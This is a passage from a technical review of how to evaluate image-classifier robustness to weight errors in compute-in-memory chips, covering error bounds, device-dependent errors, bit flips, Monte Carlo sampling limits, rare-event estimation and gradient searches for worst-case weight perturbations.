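In their 2022 paper, Yan and colleagues also varied the bound, looking for the largest one at which each network's worst-case accuracy stays within 5 points of its normal value. The table converts their results to conductance for a device with a 40 µS range, assuming the bounds are fractions of full scale.

| Network and data | Largest bound for a loss of at most 5 points | The same on a 40 µS device | Worst-case accuracy found at 0.03 (%) |
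|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 0.009 | 0.36 µS | 7.35 |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.003 | 0.12 µS | 4.27 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.005 | 0.20 µS | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | Below 0.001 | Below 0.04 µS | 0.00 |

On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, ResNet-18 had a worst-case accuracy below 20 per cent even at a bound of 0.001, compared with 65.23 per cent without errors. Yan and colleagues considered any tighter bound impractical.

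None of these tolerances is realistic for a chip like NeuRRAM. ConvNet would need a tolerance one-eighth of the chip's 1 µS, and the devices would have to stay within it despite drift. Adversarial weight training raised the tolerable bound for ConvNet and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by a factor of only about 1.7.

The last column of the table is a poor guide to robustness. At 0.03, ConvNet appears slightly better than ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 4.27 per cent against zero, and Yan and colleagues concluded from this comparison that deeper networks are more susceptible to weight errors. But in their own curves ResNet-18, the deeper of the two, tolerates errors of 0.005, while ConvNet tolerates only 0.003. ConvNet therefore ranks higher only at bounds where neither network still works. ResNet-18 also did better in the random draws at 0.03, where its lowest sampled accuracy was 88.77 per cent, against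 60.12 for ConvNet.

The reversal happens because differences below chance level have little to do with robustness. A ten-class network that gives the same answer for every image scores about 10 per cent. The existing weight attack stopped at chance level on CIFAR-10, on Tiny ImageNet (0.50 per cent, 200 classes) and on ImageNet (0.10 per cent, 1,000 classes). An error can lower accuracy further only by making the network systematically wrong. The worst LeNet, for example, assigned most images of other digits to class 1 and about 60 per cent of the true class 1 images to other classes. No designer would use such a network whether it scored 7 per cent or zero, and the difference depends only on how many of the few remaining correct answers the error changes.

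A bound therefore cannot rank networks if it is so large that they all collapse or so small that they all keep their normal accuracy. The useful range lies in between and differs by network and dataset. At a bound of 0.001, ResNet-18 loses most of its accuracy on Tiny ImageNet but still performs well on CIFAR-10. Percentiles have the same limitation. The 1st percentile accuracy of the ordinarily trained LeNet falls from 93.31 per cent at σ = 0.05 to 38.15 at 0.15 and 11.95 at 0.25, but at larger σ it only declines from 8.58 to 6.05.

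Average accuracy falls much more gradually than worst-case accuracy. In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) added Gaussian errors to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in a hundred classes. Without errors, the network classified 79.31 per cent correctly. The average was 77.24 per cent at a nominal error of 0.02 relative to the largest weight in each filter (the group of weights that produces one output channel), 71.95 at 0.03, 56.21 at 0.05 and 47.09 at 0.07. Worst-case accuracy can collapse at errors well below 0.02 even if the average loss at 0.02 is only 2 points, so a tolerance chosen from average accuracy does not guarantee a minimum accuracy.

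### Why the scale of the weights matters

Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, between layers, which passes positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying its input by ten multiplies its output by ten. Therefore, if we multiply all the weights and biases of one layer by ten and divide the weights of the next layer by ten, the network still computes exactly the same function.

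A fixed absolute error affects the original and rescaled networks differently. Suppose a path through two layers has weights 0.5 and 0.5 and an input of 1, which gives an output of 0.25. If both weights are 0.03 too high, the output is 0.53 × 0.53 = 0.281, which is 12 per cent too high. Rescaling the weights to 5 and 0.05 keeps the error-free output at 0.25, but the same errors now give 5.03 × 0.08 = 0.402, which is 61 per cent too high.

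Rescaling can also make a network look far more robust than it is. Multiplying the weights of every layer by 100, and adjusting the biases to match, scales all the outputs by the same factor, so the classifications do not change. But a bound of 0.03 now has the effect that 0.0003 had before, so worst-case accuracy under the absolute bound would rise to near normal. The chip would be no more robust, because programming assigns the largest weight to the largest conductance in both cases, so the devices would hold the same conductances with the same errors.

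It is unclear whether the 2022 results depend on scale in this way, because Yan and colleagues say that each weight changes by at most ±0.03 but give no factor relating this to the largest weight. If 0.03 is in the network's own units and a layer's largest weight is 0.3, the search allowed errors of 10 per cent of full scale, five times what th = 0.06 permits. Layers with many inputs tend to have small weights, so an absolute bound would allow especially large relative errors in wide networks. This could explain some of ResNet-18's apparent fragility at 0.03.

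Bounds that follow the size of the weights avoid the problem to different degrees.

| Type of bound | Largest error allowed on a weight w | Effect of rescaling a whole layer | Can a zero weight err? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | A fixed number b | Changes the result | Yes |
| Per layer | A share of the layer's largest weight | None | Yes |
| Per filter | A share of the filter's largest weight | None | Yes |
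| Per weight | A share of w itself | None | No |

The per-layer bound matches a chip that uses one conversion from weight to conductance for a whole layer. Under this bound, a single outlier raises the error allowed on every other weight in the layer. If one weight is 1.0 and all the others are below 0.2, a bound of 3 per cent allows an error of 0.03 on every weight, which is more than 15 per cent of each of the others. A per-filter bound better describes a chip that converts each column separately, which would confine this effect to the outlier's own column. In the percentile paper, Yan and colleagues scale errors by the largest weight but do not say whether they mean the largest in the layer or in the whole network. Under the second reading, rescaling one layer would change the errors in all the others.

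The per-weight bound allows larger errors in larger weights and no error in zero weights, as in the simulations in *CorrectNet*. This is optimistic for networks in which most weights are close to zero, because a device that should have zero conductance can still have a little, and a column sums the currents from many such devices.

Jacobson and colleagues chose the per-filter scale for this reason, and argue that "simple rescaling" of the weights cannot reduce the effect of the errors. Their printed formula doesn't quite support the claim. It makes the variance of the error proportional to the largest weight, so the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that weight. Doubling all the weights would then increase the errors by a factor of about 1.4, making them smaller relative to the weights. The claim holds if the standard deviation is proportional to the largest weight, which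 is probably what they intended.

### Errors that depend on the stored value

Measurements show that a device's error often depends on the value it holds, and that this dependence differs between memory technologies. The bounds described so far don't account for this, because they set the same limit for every device.

Shim, Meng and colleagues, in *Impact of Multilevel Retention Characteristics on RRAM based DNN Inference Engine*, programmed 2-bit RRAM cells with the two-step write-verify scheme and measured them for up to 80,000 seconds (about 22 hours). They tested roughly 70 to 100 cells for each level and temperature, from 25 to 120 °C. The average conductance fell over time, fastest at the two middle levels, where the conducting filament is weak and changes shape easily. When they put the measured drift into a simulated ResNet-18 with 4-bit weights, accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped significantly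 at 55 °C and above. Networks with 1-bit weights, which use only the lowest and highest levels, lost less accuracy but started from a lower baseline.

The abstract of *Two-step write-verify scheme and impact of the read noise* reports that cells at intermediate levels are vulnerable to read noise when the read voltage is relatively high, for example 0.2 volts.

In flash memory, by contrast, the error grows with the weight. Feng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ASSERT*, fitted an error model to measurements from compute-in-memory chips with embedded flash. In their model the variance of the error on a weight W is

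α|W| + b

where α and b come from several hundred measured multiplications under given operating conditions. A weight four times as large therefore has at most twice the standard deviation. The model's predictions agreed closely with errors measured on 100 chips (R² = 0.993). This is better evidence than most simulations have, but it concerns the overall distribution of errors. A good fit to the bulk of the errors says little about the largest ones, and a variance sets no maximum.

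A worst-case study could represent such devices by giving each weight its own limit. If the middle levels of an RRAM device err by up to 0.12 steps and the outer levels by up to 0.03, a common limit of 0.12 allows errors on the outer levels that never occur, while a common limit of 0.03 excludes some that do occur on the middle levels. Which problem matters more depends on how many weights sit at each level. In many networks most weights are close to zero, and Shim and colleagues found that the lowest level fluctuates strongly relative to its own value but has so little conductance that it barely affects the column's total.

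A single σ is also ambiguous when the error depends on the stored value. For the ferroelectric memories in the percentile paper, σ refers only to the outer levels. If a network uses all four levels equally, the memory with the larger errors at the middle levels has a root-mean-square error 2.9 times that of a uniform device with the same σ. *U-SWIM* reduces this effect with a correction factor. With σ = 0.10, its model of an RRAM device has a standard deviation of 0.057 steps at the outer levels and 0.23 at the middle ones. *U-SWIM* bases that device and a ferroelectric one on published data, then extrapolates from them to a third device, with errors six times larger at the middle levels.

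The direction of the errors matters too, because errors that share a direction add up along a column instead of cancelling. Most of these models assume an average error of zero, but the cells that Shim and colleagues measured lost conductance on average. Jacobson and colleagues suggest compensating for a non-zero average with a constant shift in the weights. This would work for a uniform offset, but the drift in RRAM depends on the stored level, the temperature and the time since programming. Shim and colleagues propose extra columns of reference cells that drift along with the others, but note that these could not fully compensate for the random fluctuations.

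### Bit errors in digital memory

A digital accelerator stores weights as bits, and its memory errors are flips from 0 to 1 or back. These flips leave nearly every weight exactly right but may make a few badly wrong, unlike the errors on an analogue chip, which make nearly every weight slightly wrong.

An 8-bit weight can be stored as a number from 0 to 255. Flipping its lowest bit changes it by 1, and flipping its highest bit changes it by 128, about half of full scale. A perturbation bound of 0.03 of full scale allows a change of at most 7.65 steps, which permits any combination of flips in the lowest three bits but excludes any single flip in the upper five. An analogue bound like this cannot replace a limit on bit errors, because it excludes the flips that do the most harm.

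Evaluators can describe bit errors by a flip rate or by a number of flips. With a flip rate p, each bit flips independently with probability p, and the root-mean-square error of an 8-bit weight is about 0.58 × √p of full scale. A rate of 0.2 per cent gives roughly 0.027, the same as the Gaussian errors in the LeNet example, although about 98 per cent of the weights have no error. Two error sets can therefore have the same root-mean-square error and still be very different.

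A bit-flip rate defines a probability distribution, so it suits averages and percentiles. It does not define a useful absolute worst case, because any rate above zero allows every bit in the memory to flip, just as Gaussian programming error allows a weight to take any value. A useful absolute minimum accuracy requires a limit on the number of flips, just as it requires write-verify to limit programming error on an analogue chip.

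An evaluator can derive such a limit from the bit-flip rate. ResNet-18 has about 11.2 million weights, or 90 million bits at 8 bits each. At one flip per million bits, an average memory contains 90 flips, and hardly any contains more than 140. The evaluator could therefore allow 140 flips and search for the most harmful places to put them. The resulting accuracy would be much lower than with random flips, because only about one random flip in eight hits the highest bit of a weight, and mostly in unimportant weights, while a search can put all 140 in the highest bits of the most sensitive weights. Even ten flips can be placed in about 10⁷³ ways, too many to test them all.

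Error correction widens the gap between random and deliberate flips. A common code adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data and can repair any single flip in the resulting group of 72. If random errors flip one bit per million, only about one ResNet-18 memory in 280 would contain a group with two or more flips, which the code cannot repair. An attacker who can choose which bits to flip needs only two flips in one group to cause the same failure.

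## What random sampling can and cannot show

After choosing an error set, most researchers use Monte Carlo sampling to estimate how the network performs under those errors. Sampling gives reliable averages and usable percentiles, but very little information about the minimum accuracy.

### The Monte Carlo procedure

Yan and colleagues describe the usual procedure in their 2022 conference paper. The evaluator uses physical measurements to build a statistical model of device variation and a model of the circuit, then works out which value each memory device should hold for the trained network. In each run, a program draws a random error for every device, adds the errors to the weights, classifies the whole test set and records the accuracy. One run simulates one chip. The evaluator repeats this until the distribution of accuracies stops changing, or "converges".

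Some features of the accuracy distribution take far more runs to estimate than others, and the mean takes the fewest. If the accuracies have a standard deviation of s, the mean of N runs has a standard error of s/√N. In the *U-SWIM* simulation of LeNet, s was 0.31 percentage points, so 100 runs would give the mean to within about 0.06 points (two standard errors).

Estimates of percentiles converge more slowly than estimates of the mean, because only chips with accuracies near the percentile help to locate it. If accuracies follow a Gaussian, the standard error of the 1st percentile is 3.7 times that of the mean for the same number of runs, so estimating the percentile with the same precision takes about 14 times as many runs.

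The lowest accuracy found by random sampling doesn't converge in any useful sense. A long series of runs without a new low shows that lower accuracies are rare, but they may still exist and be much lower. Qin and colleagues warn that average statistics can appear to converge after 100,000 runs even when those runs have missed the worst failures by a wide margin.

### A unit with 10,000 inputs

The size of that margin is easy to calculate for a single linear unit, which multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. Suppose it has 10,000 inputs, all equal to 1, and each weight has an independent random error drawn uniformly between −0.03 and +0.03. The output then shifts by the sum of the 10,000 errors.

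The largest possible shift is 10,000 × 0.03 = 300, which occurs when every error is +0.03. A random shift is usually much smaller. Each error has a standard deviation of 0.03/√3 = 0.0173, and the sum of 10,000 independent errors has a standard deviation 100 times as large, or 1.73.

Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a large sum of independent, bounded errors. For this unit, the probability of a shift of at least t satisfies

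P(shift ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t²/(10,000 × 0.06²)) = exp(−t²/18)

where 0.06 is the width of each error's range. For half the largest shift, t = 150, the limit is exp(−1,250), which is below 10⁻⁵⁴⁰. For a tenth of it, t = 30, the limit is exp(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²². The true probability at t = 30 is smaller still, around 10⁻⁶⁷, because the inequality uses only the range of the errors and not the fact that they spread evenly across it.

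Drawing more samples hardly helps. The largest shift is typically about 4.9 in 300 draws, 6.6 in 10,000, 7.5 in 100,000 and 11 in ten billion, which is still less than 4 per cent of the maximum. The largest shift grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws, so doubling it means raising that number to the fourth power. An evaluator who has made 100,000 draws would need about 10²⁰ to find a shift twice as large.

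The gap widens with the number of independent errors, because the largest possible shift grows in proportion to that number, while the typical shift grows only with its square root. With 100 inputs instead of 10,000, the largest possible shift would be 3, and the worst of 100,000 random draws would reach about a quarter of that.

Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Search Shows That Random-Device Testing Underestimates Worst-Case Error*, give a formula for the same effect. They simulated optical processors with 32 physical tolerances, such as the alignment of a lens, and compared random devices with devices found by search. If D tolerances contribute equally and their effects simply add up, the worst device's excess error over the average is about

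√(3D/(2 ln N))

times the excess of the worst of N random devices. For D = 32 and N = 1,000 this is 2.6. The ratios they measured for networks trained on random devices ranged from 2.0 to 5.4, and they offer the formula only as intuition. For the 10,000-input unit and 100,000 draws it gives 36, close to the 40 that follows from the figures above.

Real networks are not linear, but their outputs behave similarly under independent errors. In *Uncertainty Modeling of Emerging Device based Computing-in-Memory Neural Accelerators*, Yan, Juan and colleagues (2021) found the Gaussian pattern described earlier for LeNet in all seven networks they tested, up to the 110-layer ResNet-110. This supports the comparison for typical chips but gives no evidence about changes of ten or twenty standard deviations, because the 10,000 draws per network would rarely include a change of more than four.

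An error can also ruin a network without causing the largest possible shift. If a decision changes once the output has moved by 30, random sampling will make the decision look safe, although an error a tenth as large as the permitted maximum on every weight would change it.

### If the errors share a cause

Hoeffding's inequality requires independent errors. If every pair of errors in the 10,000-input unit has a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the shift rises from 1.73 to 17. With a correlation of 0.1 it is 55, so a shift of 150 is less than three standard deviations away. If the shared cause is roughly Gaussian, two or three chips in a thousand would exceed that shift, and 10,000 random draws would include more than twenty of them. With independent errors, the probability of exceeding it is below 10⁻⁵⁴⁰.

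Sampling works well in this situation only if the simulation includes the shared cause, and most simulations leave it out. *Few-Shot Testing* (2024), a study of how to test networks on memristors (the class of device that includes RRAM), notes that temperature can change the distribution of conductances over time, yet its simulations draw each weight's error independently. Warming would affect many devices on a chip together. An evaluator can represent this by drawing one shared shift for the whole chip and then adding an individual error for each device. Measuring how large the shared shift should be is harder.

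Roy and colleagues used processors with four layers and eight tolerances per layer. To test the effect of sharing directly, they forced each tolerance to take the same value in all four layers. On two of the three tasks, the searched error changed by at most 2 per cent, while the worst error among 200 random devices rose by 14 to 48 per cent. On these tasks, sampling came closer to the searched error because it found worse devices. On the third task, the searched error itself fell by 14 to 45 per cent. Tying the tolerances also removes many combinations from the error set, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of correlation.

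### Confidence limits for failure rates and percentiles

An evaluator who finds no failures in N draws has not shown that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

p ≈ 3/N

so a rate above 3/N would have produced at least one failure with a probability of more than 95 per cent. With one failure the limit rises to about 4.7/N, and with two to 6.3/N.

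The limit depends slightly on the convention used. For no failures in 1,000 draws, Roy and colleagues report a limit of 0.37 per cent instead of 0.30 because they use the upper end of a two-sided 95 per cent interval. They also tested 120 models, so some of the limits are likely to be wrong by chance. A one-sided limit that holds for all 120 at once is 0.78 per cent.

The formula gives the number of draws needed to support a safety claim. The level D allowance in ISO 26262 works out to about one vehicle in 10,500, so an evaluator would need about 31,500 failure-free draws to support it. A rate of one in a billion would need three billion. Both figures assume that the simulated errors have the same distribution as the real ones, and taking more draws cannot correct a wrong distribution.

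By the same calculation, we can be 95 per cent confident that at most 3/N of all chips fall below the lowest sampled accuracy. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the lowest accuracy in 100,000 draws was 88.77 per cent, so with the same confidence, at most three chips in 100,000 would score lower under the assumed errors. This is strong evidence about how often such chips occur, but it does not show whether they would score 88 per cent or zero.

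Nuclear engineers routinely use this reasoning. They run a reactor simulation 59 times with random inputs and take the largest result, which has a 95.2 per cent probability (1 − 0.95⁵⁹) of exceeding the 95th percentile. For the 1st percentile of accuracy, the evaluator correspondingly tests 299 chips and takes the lowest accuracy.

That gives only a cautious lower limit for the percentile. A study that reports an estimate should also give a two-sided interval, which requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Among 10,000 random chips, the number below the true 1st percentile follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 10, so it lies between about 80 and 120 in 95 per cent of cases. The evaluator can therefore sort the accuracies and use about the 80th and 120th lowest as the limits of a 95 per cent interval for the true percentile.

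With 300 draws, we expect only three chips below the 1st percentile, and there is a 5 per cent chance of drawing none. The table compares the most common sample sizes in this field.

| Number of draws | Limit on the failure rate if no chip fails (%) | Accuracies that enclose the 1st percentile | Typical largest shift in the 10,000-input unit (maximum 300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | Lowest to about 10th lowest | 4.9 |
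| 10,000 | 0.03 | About 80th to 120th lowest | 6.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | About 938th to 1,062nd lowest | 7.5 |

All these intervals also refer to one fixed set of test images, so more draws do not reduce the uncertainty from the limited number of images.

### How many draws studies use

Published accounts disagree on how many runs are normal. In 2022, Yan and colleagues wrote that existing studies generally used close to 10,000 runs. They considered this enough for average accuracy on empirical grounds, but acknowledged that no theory guaranteed it. In their percentile paper a year later, they put existing practice at around 300 runs and called that number sufficient "according to the central limit theorem".

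Three hundred runs are usually enough to estimate the mean accuracy. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent draws is approximately Gaussian, which justifies the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side. If accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, 300 runs give the mean to within about 0.6 points.

Yan and colleagues used 10,000 runs for their own results and reported a 95 per cent confidence interval of ±0.009 (0.9 percentage points) for the 1st percentile, again citing the central limit theorem. The theorem in its ordinary form does not apply to a percentile. The figure is also implausible as an interval for the mean, because with 10,000 runs it would imply that accuracies have a standard deviation of 46 points, which is possible only if nearly every chip has an accuracy close to either 100 per cent or zero.

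A version of the theorem does exist for percentiles. It gives the standard error as

√(q(1 − q)/N) / f

where q is 0.01 for the 1st percentile and f is the density of chips at that accuracy, meaning the share of chips per unit of accuracy. The interval is therefore narrow where many chips have similar accuracies and wide where they are spread out. At N = 10,000, ±0.9 points corresponds to about 0.2 per cent of chips per percentage point of accuracy. If accuracies are Gaussian, their standard deviation would have to be about 12 points.

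An interval of ±0.009, or 0.9 points, is believable for a network under strong errors but not under weak ones. With the spread of 0.31 points from *U-SWIM*, the interval would be only ±0.02 points. One figure therefore cannot be right for every network and error level in the paper, though ±0.009 may be a reasonable upper limit. Yan and colleagues also average each reported result over five runs but do not state whether the interval applies to one run or to the average. Giving the 80th and 120th lowest accuracies beside each result would have avoided the problem and required no further simulation.

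Yan and colleagues also use the smaller number of draws, 300, in their training method. After five warm-up rounds of training, the method compares three candidate networks at the end of each round and continues from the one with the highest estimated 1st percentile accuracy. The comparisons stop once the strength of the training noise has been chosen. Each estimate is the third-lowest accuracy in 300 draws, which can lie anywhere between about the 0.2th and the 2.4th percentile, so chance will often decide between similar candidates. Yan and colleagues recognise that estimates from so few runs are imperfect, and argue that making more estimates reduces the effect. Their final networks did improve when tested with 10,000 draws, which suggests that the sampling error was tolerable for training, though it would be too large for a published comparison.

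The 2022 paper used its 100,000 draws as a baseline for the search method. That is more than enough draws to estimate the 1st percentile and to support a claim about failures as rare as 3 in 100,000. But the paper reports only the lowest accuracy among them, and the minimum is the one feature of the distribution that the draws estimate badly.

### Estimating the probability of rare failures

Plain sampling becomes impractical for failures much rarer than one in a million. Other fields have developed ways to estimate such probabilities with far fewer simulations. Circuit designers need them because a memory chip contains millions of identical cells. *Rare event simulation for electronic circuit design* (Jonsson and Lelong, 2021) gives the example of a manufacturer that makes a million one-megabit memories and tolerates 100 defective cells in total. Each cell may then fail with probability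 at most 10⁻¹⁰.

In importance sampling, the evaluator draws from an altered distribution in which failures are common, then weights each failure by the draw's probability density under the true distribution divided by its density under the altered one. The weights correct for the change of distribution.

For example, suppose the errors in the 10,000-input unit are Gaussian with the same standard deviation as before, 0.0173. Raising the mean of every error by 0.003 moves the average shift to 30, so half of all draws exceed 30. After correcting for the raised mean, about 2,000 draws are enough to estimate the true probability of exceeding 30, which is 10⁻⁶⁷, to within roughly 10 per cent.

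The calculation works because the harmful direction is known in advance. Jonsson and Lelong's procedure finds this direction from a first random sample, by choosing the change in the means that minimises the variance of the final estimate. It then uses a second, independent sample to compute the estimate and its confidence interval. Jonsson and Lelong report that this can replace millions or billions of runs with a few hundred or a few thousand. The same approach also gives the percentile for a chosen failure probability, which a designer working to a safety standard would want.

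Several of its assumptions are doubtful for neural networks. The circuits have between a few tens and several thousand random variables, whereas ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. Jonsson and Lelong observe that circuit outputs are usually mildly non-linear functions of the variables, and warn that a badly chosen distribution can make the estimate worse than plain sampling. If a network fails in many unrelated directions and the altered distribution covers only one, the estimate will probably be far too low, and the results may give no sign of it. Hard write-verify limits are also a problem, because the altered distribution has to include every error that the true one allows, and shifting the mean of a uniform error excludes some of them. The evaluator would have to make errors near one limit more likely instead of moving the whole range.

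Multilevel splitting does not need a direction. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, chose it because importance sampling scales poorly with the number of variables. They estimated the probability that a random change to a network's input causes a mistake. Translated to weight errors, the method would work as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 random chips and rank them by how close each is to failing.
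2. Keep the worst tenth, and copy them until there are 10,000 again.
3. Change each copy in many small random steps, rejecting any step that would make it better than the threshold set by the worst tenth.
4. Repeat until at least a tenth of the chips fail, then multiply the shares together.

Each round except the last contributes a factor of one tenth, so estimating a failure probability of 10⁻²² takes about 22 rounds, none of which involves sampling an event rarer than one in ten.

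Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal proofs had shown that the network could violate 172 of 500 properties. Splitting found a violation of each of the 172, but plain sampling with ten billion draws missed eight of the rarest. On an image network with about two million parameters, splitting's estimates agreed with those from plain sampling wherever plain sampling was feasible.

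The small random steps must make the copies different enough from one another, or the estimate is biased. Webb and colleagues needed more steps for inputs with more dimensions. A network has many more weights than an image has pixels, so the number of steps needed could be a serious obstacle. The method can also take a lot of computation. With 10,000 chips and 1,000 steps per copy, every round after the first takes ten million evaluations, and each evaluation means classifying the whole test set. At those settings, splitting would need fewer evaluations than plain sampling only for failures rarer than about one in a million, although fewer chips or steps might be enough.

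The theory also assumes a continuous measure, but accuracy changes in steps of one image, so many chips tie. A possible solution is to rank chips by their margins. An image's margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, and the network misclassifies the image when the margin is negative. Accuracy falls below 80 per cent when more than a fifth of the margins are negative, so the 20th percentile of a chip's margins would be a continuous measure of how close it is to falling below 80 per cent.

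Circuit designers use a third approach, called worst-case distance. They look for the failing combination of errors closest to the intended values, measured in standard deviations, and convert that distance into a probability. In the Gaussian version of the 10,000-input unit, the closest combination that causes a shift of 30 is an error of 0.003 on every weight. It lies 17.3 standard deviations away, which gives a failure probability of 10⁻⁶⁷ without any sampling. The conversion is exact for a linear unit. For a network with many separate groups of failing errors, it would understate the probability, and finding the closest failing combination requires an optimisation search.

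Roy and colleagues found that extrapolating from the worst random draws to save computation was unreliable. They drew 100,000 random devices for one model on each of four tasks and fitted a standard curve for extreme values to the worst of them. On two tasks, the fitted curve's maximum error was lower than an error their search had already found.

Nobody seems to have applied importance sampling or splitting to the weight errors of a compute-in-memory network. Either method would address how likely a chip is to fall below a tolerable accuracy, the question that the unsupported figure of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ was meant to settle. Probabilities that small are within reach in principle. In one experiment, Webb and colleagues set their method to stop only below about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. But any estimate that small would depend almost entirely on the assumption that errors are independent. For example, *The Probabilistic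 Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* (2019) proves that if neurons fail outright and independently, the probability of losing more than a given share of a layer's weights falls exponentially with the number of neurons. A common cause that disabled many neurons together would remove that protection. Estimates of failure rates around one in 10,000 depend less on independence, and they are also in the range that a designer could use.

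### What the draws reveal about direction

An evaluator who records only the accuracy of each draw discards useful information. Suppose half the inputs to the 10,000-input unit are −1 instead of +1, and the evaluator does not know which. The most harmful error must then be positive on some weights and negative on others. The evaluator can estimate these signs by keeping the individual errors from each draw and checking, for each weight, whether a positive error tended to raise or lower the output.

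With 300 draws, this identifies the right direction for only 57 per cent of the weights. But setting every error to its limit in the identified direction gives a shift of about 41, more than eight times the largest shift in the 300 draws. The same construction gives a shift of about 205 with 10,000 draws and above 299 with 100,000. The random draws contain nearly all the information needed to build the worst error, even though none of them comes close to it.

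Estimates for individual weights remain noisy. In *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025) use random samples to estimate how much each uncertain input contributes to the variation in an analogue network's output, in models with more than 10,000 such inputs. In a test case with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 samples, the estimated shares added up to far more than 100 per cent, the maximum possible, because noise inflated hundreds of tiny contributions. They therefore filter out shares too small to distinguish from zero. This filtering is sensible for finding the few most important devices, but a worst-case error can consist of thousands of contributions that are each negligible.

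An evaluator who knows the network's weights does not need to infer directions from random draws, because one gradient calculation gives the direction for every weight.

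## Searching for the worst error, and proving a limit

An optimisation search uses gradients to construct a harmful error, often in a few hundred steps. The bound allows this error, so the worst case is at least this bad, but only a proof can rule out a more harmful error.

### Why a search needs a surrogate

The gradient of accuracy can't guide a search for the worst error, because it is zero almost everywhere. Accuracy depends only on how many images the network classifies correctly, and a small change in a weight usually leaves that number unchanged. Suppose a network gives the correct class of an image a score of 5 and the next-highest class a score of 3. If a small change in one weight lowers the first score to 4.9, the network still classifies the image correctly.

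A search therefore minimises a surrogate, a smoother quantity that tends to fall when accuracy falls. The margin is an obvious basis for one. In the example the margin is 5 − 3 = 2, and the small weight change lowers it to 1.9. The search can add up

max{margin, 0}

over all images and minimise the total. An image that the network classifies correctly contributes its margin. A misclassified image contributes nothing, so the search stops working on it and concentrates on the others. The total is zero only when no image has a positive margin, and accuracy is then zero too (apart from ties).

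While an image's margin stays above zero, lowering it reduces the surrogate but not the accuracy. For example, lowering one image's margin from 2 to 1 reduces the surrogate by 1 without changing any classification. Lowering another's from 0.1 to −0.1 reduces the surrogate by only 0.1, although it makes the network misclassify one more image. A search that minimizes the surrogate may therefore make the first change instead of the second, and finish with many images that are almost misclassified.

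The other common surrogate is cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise in training. It is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability, so a search for harmful errors maximises it. The table shows how strongly each objective pushes a margin down in a two-class network.

| Objective | Push on an image with margin 2 | Push on an image with margin −3 |
|---|---|---|
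| Accuracy | 0 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| max{margin, 0} | 1 | 0 |

The gradient of cross-entropy is eight times larger for the image that the network already gets wrong. This probably explains much of the difference between the published searches.

### Projected gradient descent on the weights

Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, took a method for altering images, projected gradient descent (PGD), and applied it to weights. Their weight PGD starts from the trained weights and repeats two operations:

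1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy, and move every weight by a fixed step in the direction that increases it.
2. If a weight is now further from its trained value than the bound allows, set it back to the limit.

The first operation uses only the sign of each gradient, so a weight with a small influence moves as far as one with a large influence. This suits a bound that applies to each weight separately. Wherever the loss is roughly linear, the most harmful error pushes every weight to one of its limits, and the sign of the gradient determines which one. The second operation is the projection.

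Tsai and colleagues ran 100 or 200 search steps on a digit classifier with four fully connected layers, and found that ordinary training left it fragile. Their formula refers to a single image and its label, and they do not say in the main text whether the same error had to apply to every test image, as it must on a chip.

The attack that stopped exactly at chance level on every dataset except MNIST was a modified weight PGD, which Yan and colleagues used as a baseline in 2022. Cross-entropy could produce this result. Suppose the damaged network assigns every image to one class with great confidence. It then misclassifies nine in ten CIFAR-10 images, and each of these contributes to the gradient with a weight close to 1. If the network gives the remaining tenth a probability of 0.9999 for their correct class, each of those contributes with a weight of only 0.0001. The search therefore keeps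 making the network more confident in its existing mistakes and does little to cause new ones.

The modification could also be responsible. Yan and colleagues describe weight PGD as a search for the smallest error that makes an attack succeed, but the version Tsai and colleagues print has a fixed bound and a fixed number of steps. If the modified version stopped once it met some success criterion, that might be why it stopped at chance level. The 2022 paper says only that the change was slight.

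### The Lagrange-multiplier method

The search that Yan and colleagues proposed in 2022, and later named LWC (Lagrange-based worst-case analysis), enforces the bound indirectly. It minimises

c × (total surrogate over all images) + (largest error on any weight − bound)

where c is a positive constant. A large c makes the search concentrate on damage and accept large errors, and a small c keeps the errors small. The bound itself is a constant in this formula and has no effect on the gradient, so everything depends on finding the right c. The procedure is a binary search:

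1. Choose a value of c and run gradient descent on the errors until it settles.
2. If the largest error exceeds the bound, reduce c. Otherwise, increase it.
3. Repeat, halving the remaining range each time, and report the accuracy for the largest c that respects the bound.

For LeNet, Yan and colleagues plotted the largest error against c from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁷, and it always grew with c. Halving that range ten times on a logarithmic scale would locate c to within about 1 per cent, and each halving requires a complete run of gradient descent.

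They state that for some value of c the solution matches that of the original bounded problem, but this is not guaranteed for a neural network. Suppose the lowest possible total is 100 with errors up to 0.01, 60 with errors up to 0.03, and zero with errors up to 0.04. The formula then selects 0.01 when c is below 0.0003 and 0.04 when c is above it, but never 0.03. With a bound of 0.03, the binary search would report the damage done by errors of 0.01. Jumps like this are most likely where accuracy falls steeply as the errors grow, which is also where the answer matters most.

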